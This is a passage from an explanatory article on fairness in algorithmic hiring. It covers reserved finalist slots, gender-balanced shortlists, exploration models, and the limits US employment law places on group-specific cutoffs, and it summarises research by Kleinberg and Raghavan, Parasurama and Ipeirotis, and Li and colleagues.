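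The size of the minority group matters as much. If it is a quarter the size of the majority, reserving one of two finalist places for it does not raise average quality, however large the bias is. With 100 majority applicants and 25 minority applicants, the best minority applicant is about as good, on average, as the second-best majority applicant, so replacing one with the other gains nothing even when the committee has ignored the minority group completely. Reserving one place is safer when there are more than two finalists. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, with enough applicants, if the rule helps with a given number of finalists, it also helps with one more.

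These results depend on the assumption that the groups have equally good applicants, which is also what separates World 1 from World 2. The researchers show how to estimate *β* from a committee's past offers, but the estimate treats any shortfall in minority hires as bias, so an employer cannot use it to test the assumption. The rule does produce some evidence, because the employer interviews the added finalist, but that person is the group's top-ranked applicant, so the employer learns little about those ranked lower.

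### From a balanced shortlist to a job

A gender-balanced shortlist does little to balance hires when managers judge by the same criteria as the algorithm. Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated this effect at eight technology firms. In jobs where women were a minority of applicants, they averaged 31% of applicants. Forcing the shortlist to be half women raised their share of simulated hires only to 41%, although the simulated managers had no bias against women. In engineering and technical jobs, women were 23% of applicants, 50% of the shortlist and 36% of simulated hires.

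The algorithm's scores and the managers' had an average correlation of 0.43. The correlation was higher in finance and engineering than in legal jobs, perhaps because software and managers can both judge technical skills from a résumé. In the simulation, women fell from half the shortlist to 36% of hires because of the lower cutoff that had put more women on the shortlist. An outsider who saw that drop might accuse the managers of bias.

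The researchers' alternative algorithm also picks equal numbers of men and women, but it tries to match the scores the manager is likely to give them. It produced the highest share of women hired of the seven methods they compared, with little loss of quality. The quality figures are weak evidence, because the data had no measure of job performance and the researchers generated each applicant's true quality themselves. Requiring the shortlist to match the mix of applicants slightly reduced the share of women hired, because women in these data were already more likely than men to pass the screen. An employer should check whether its screen favors men or women before imposing any such rule.

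### Legal limits in the United States

Parasurama and Ipeirotis note that diversity policies usually apply to the shortlist because US employment law prohibits hiring quotas. But their balanced shortlist uses a lower cutoff for women than for men, and Title VII bans different cutoffs by sex or race on employment tests. An employer that built such a shortlist from test scores could therefore break the law, even if it was trying to correct a bias.

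The exploration model raises a similar problem, because it used race, ethnicity and sex both to predict success and to calculate bonuses. When Li and colleagues tested a version without these inputs, the Black and Hispanic share of interviews fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' share, and the hiring yield fell slightly. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%, and the White share fell from 33% to 23%. Most applicants were Asian, but without data on race the model treated many of them as unusual because their education and work histories varied. Rewarding unusual applicants therefore does not reliably help the group that a score underrates.

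The researchers also tried a standard model with a quota that matched interviews to the mix of applicants. Only about 10% of its interviews would have led to a hire, no better than the recruiters' rate. The quota forced the model to pick about one Black or Hispanic applicant from each batch of 100, whether the batch contained several strong candidates or none.

Random advancement is easier to defend because everyone below the cutoff can have the same chance, regardless of group. The employer needs to know applicants' race or sex only afterwards, to compare the results. If group B's scores turn out to be biased downward, a US employer has to find the part of the score that causes the bias and change it for everyone, for instance by scoring applications against a rubric of job-relevant criteria. It then has to draw another sample to check whether the new score works.
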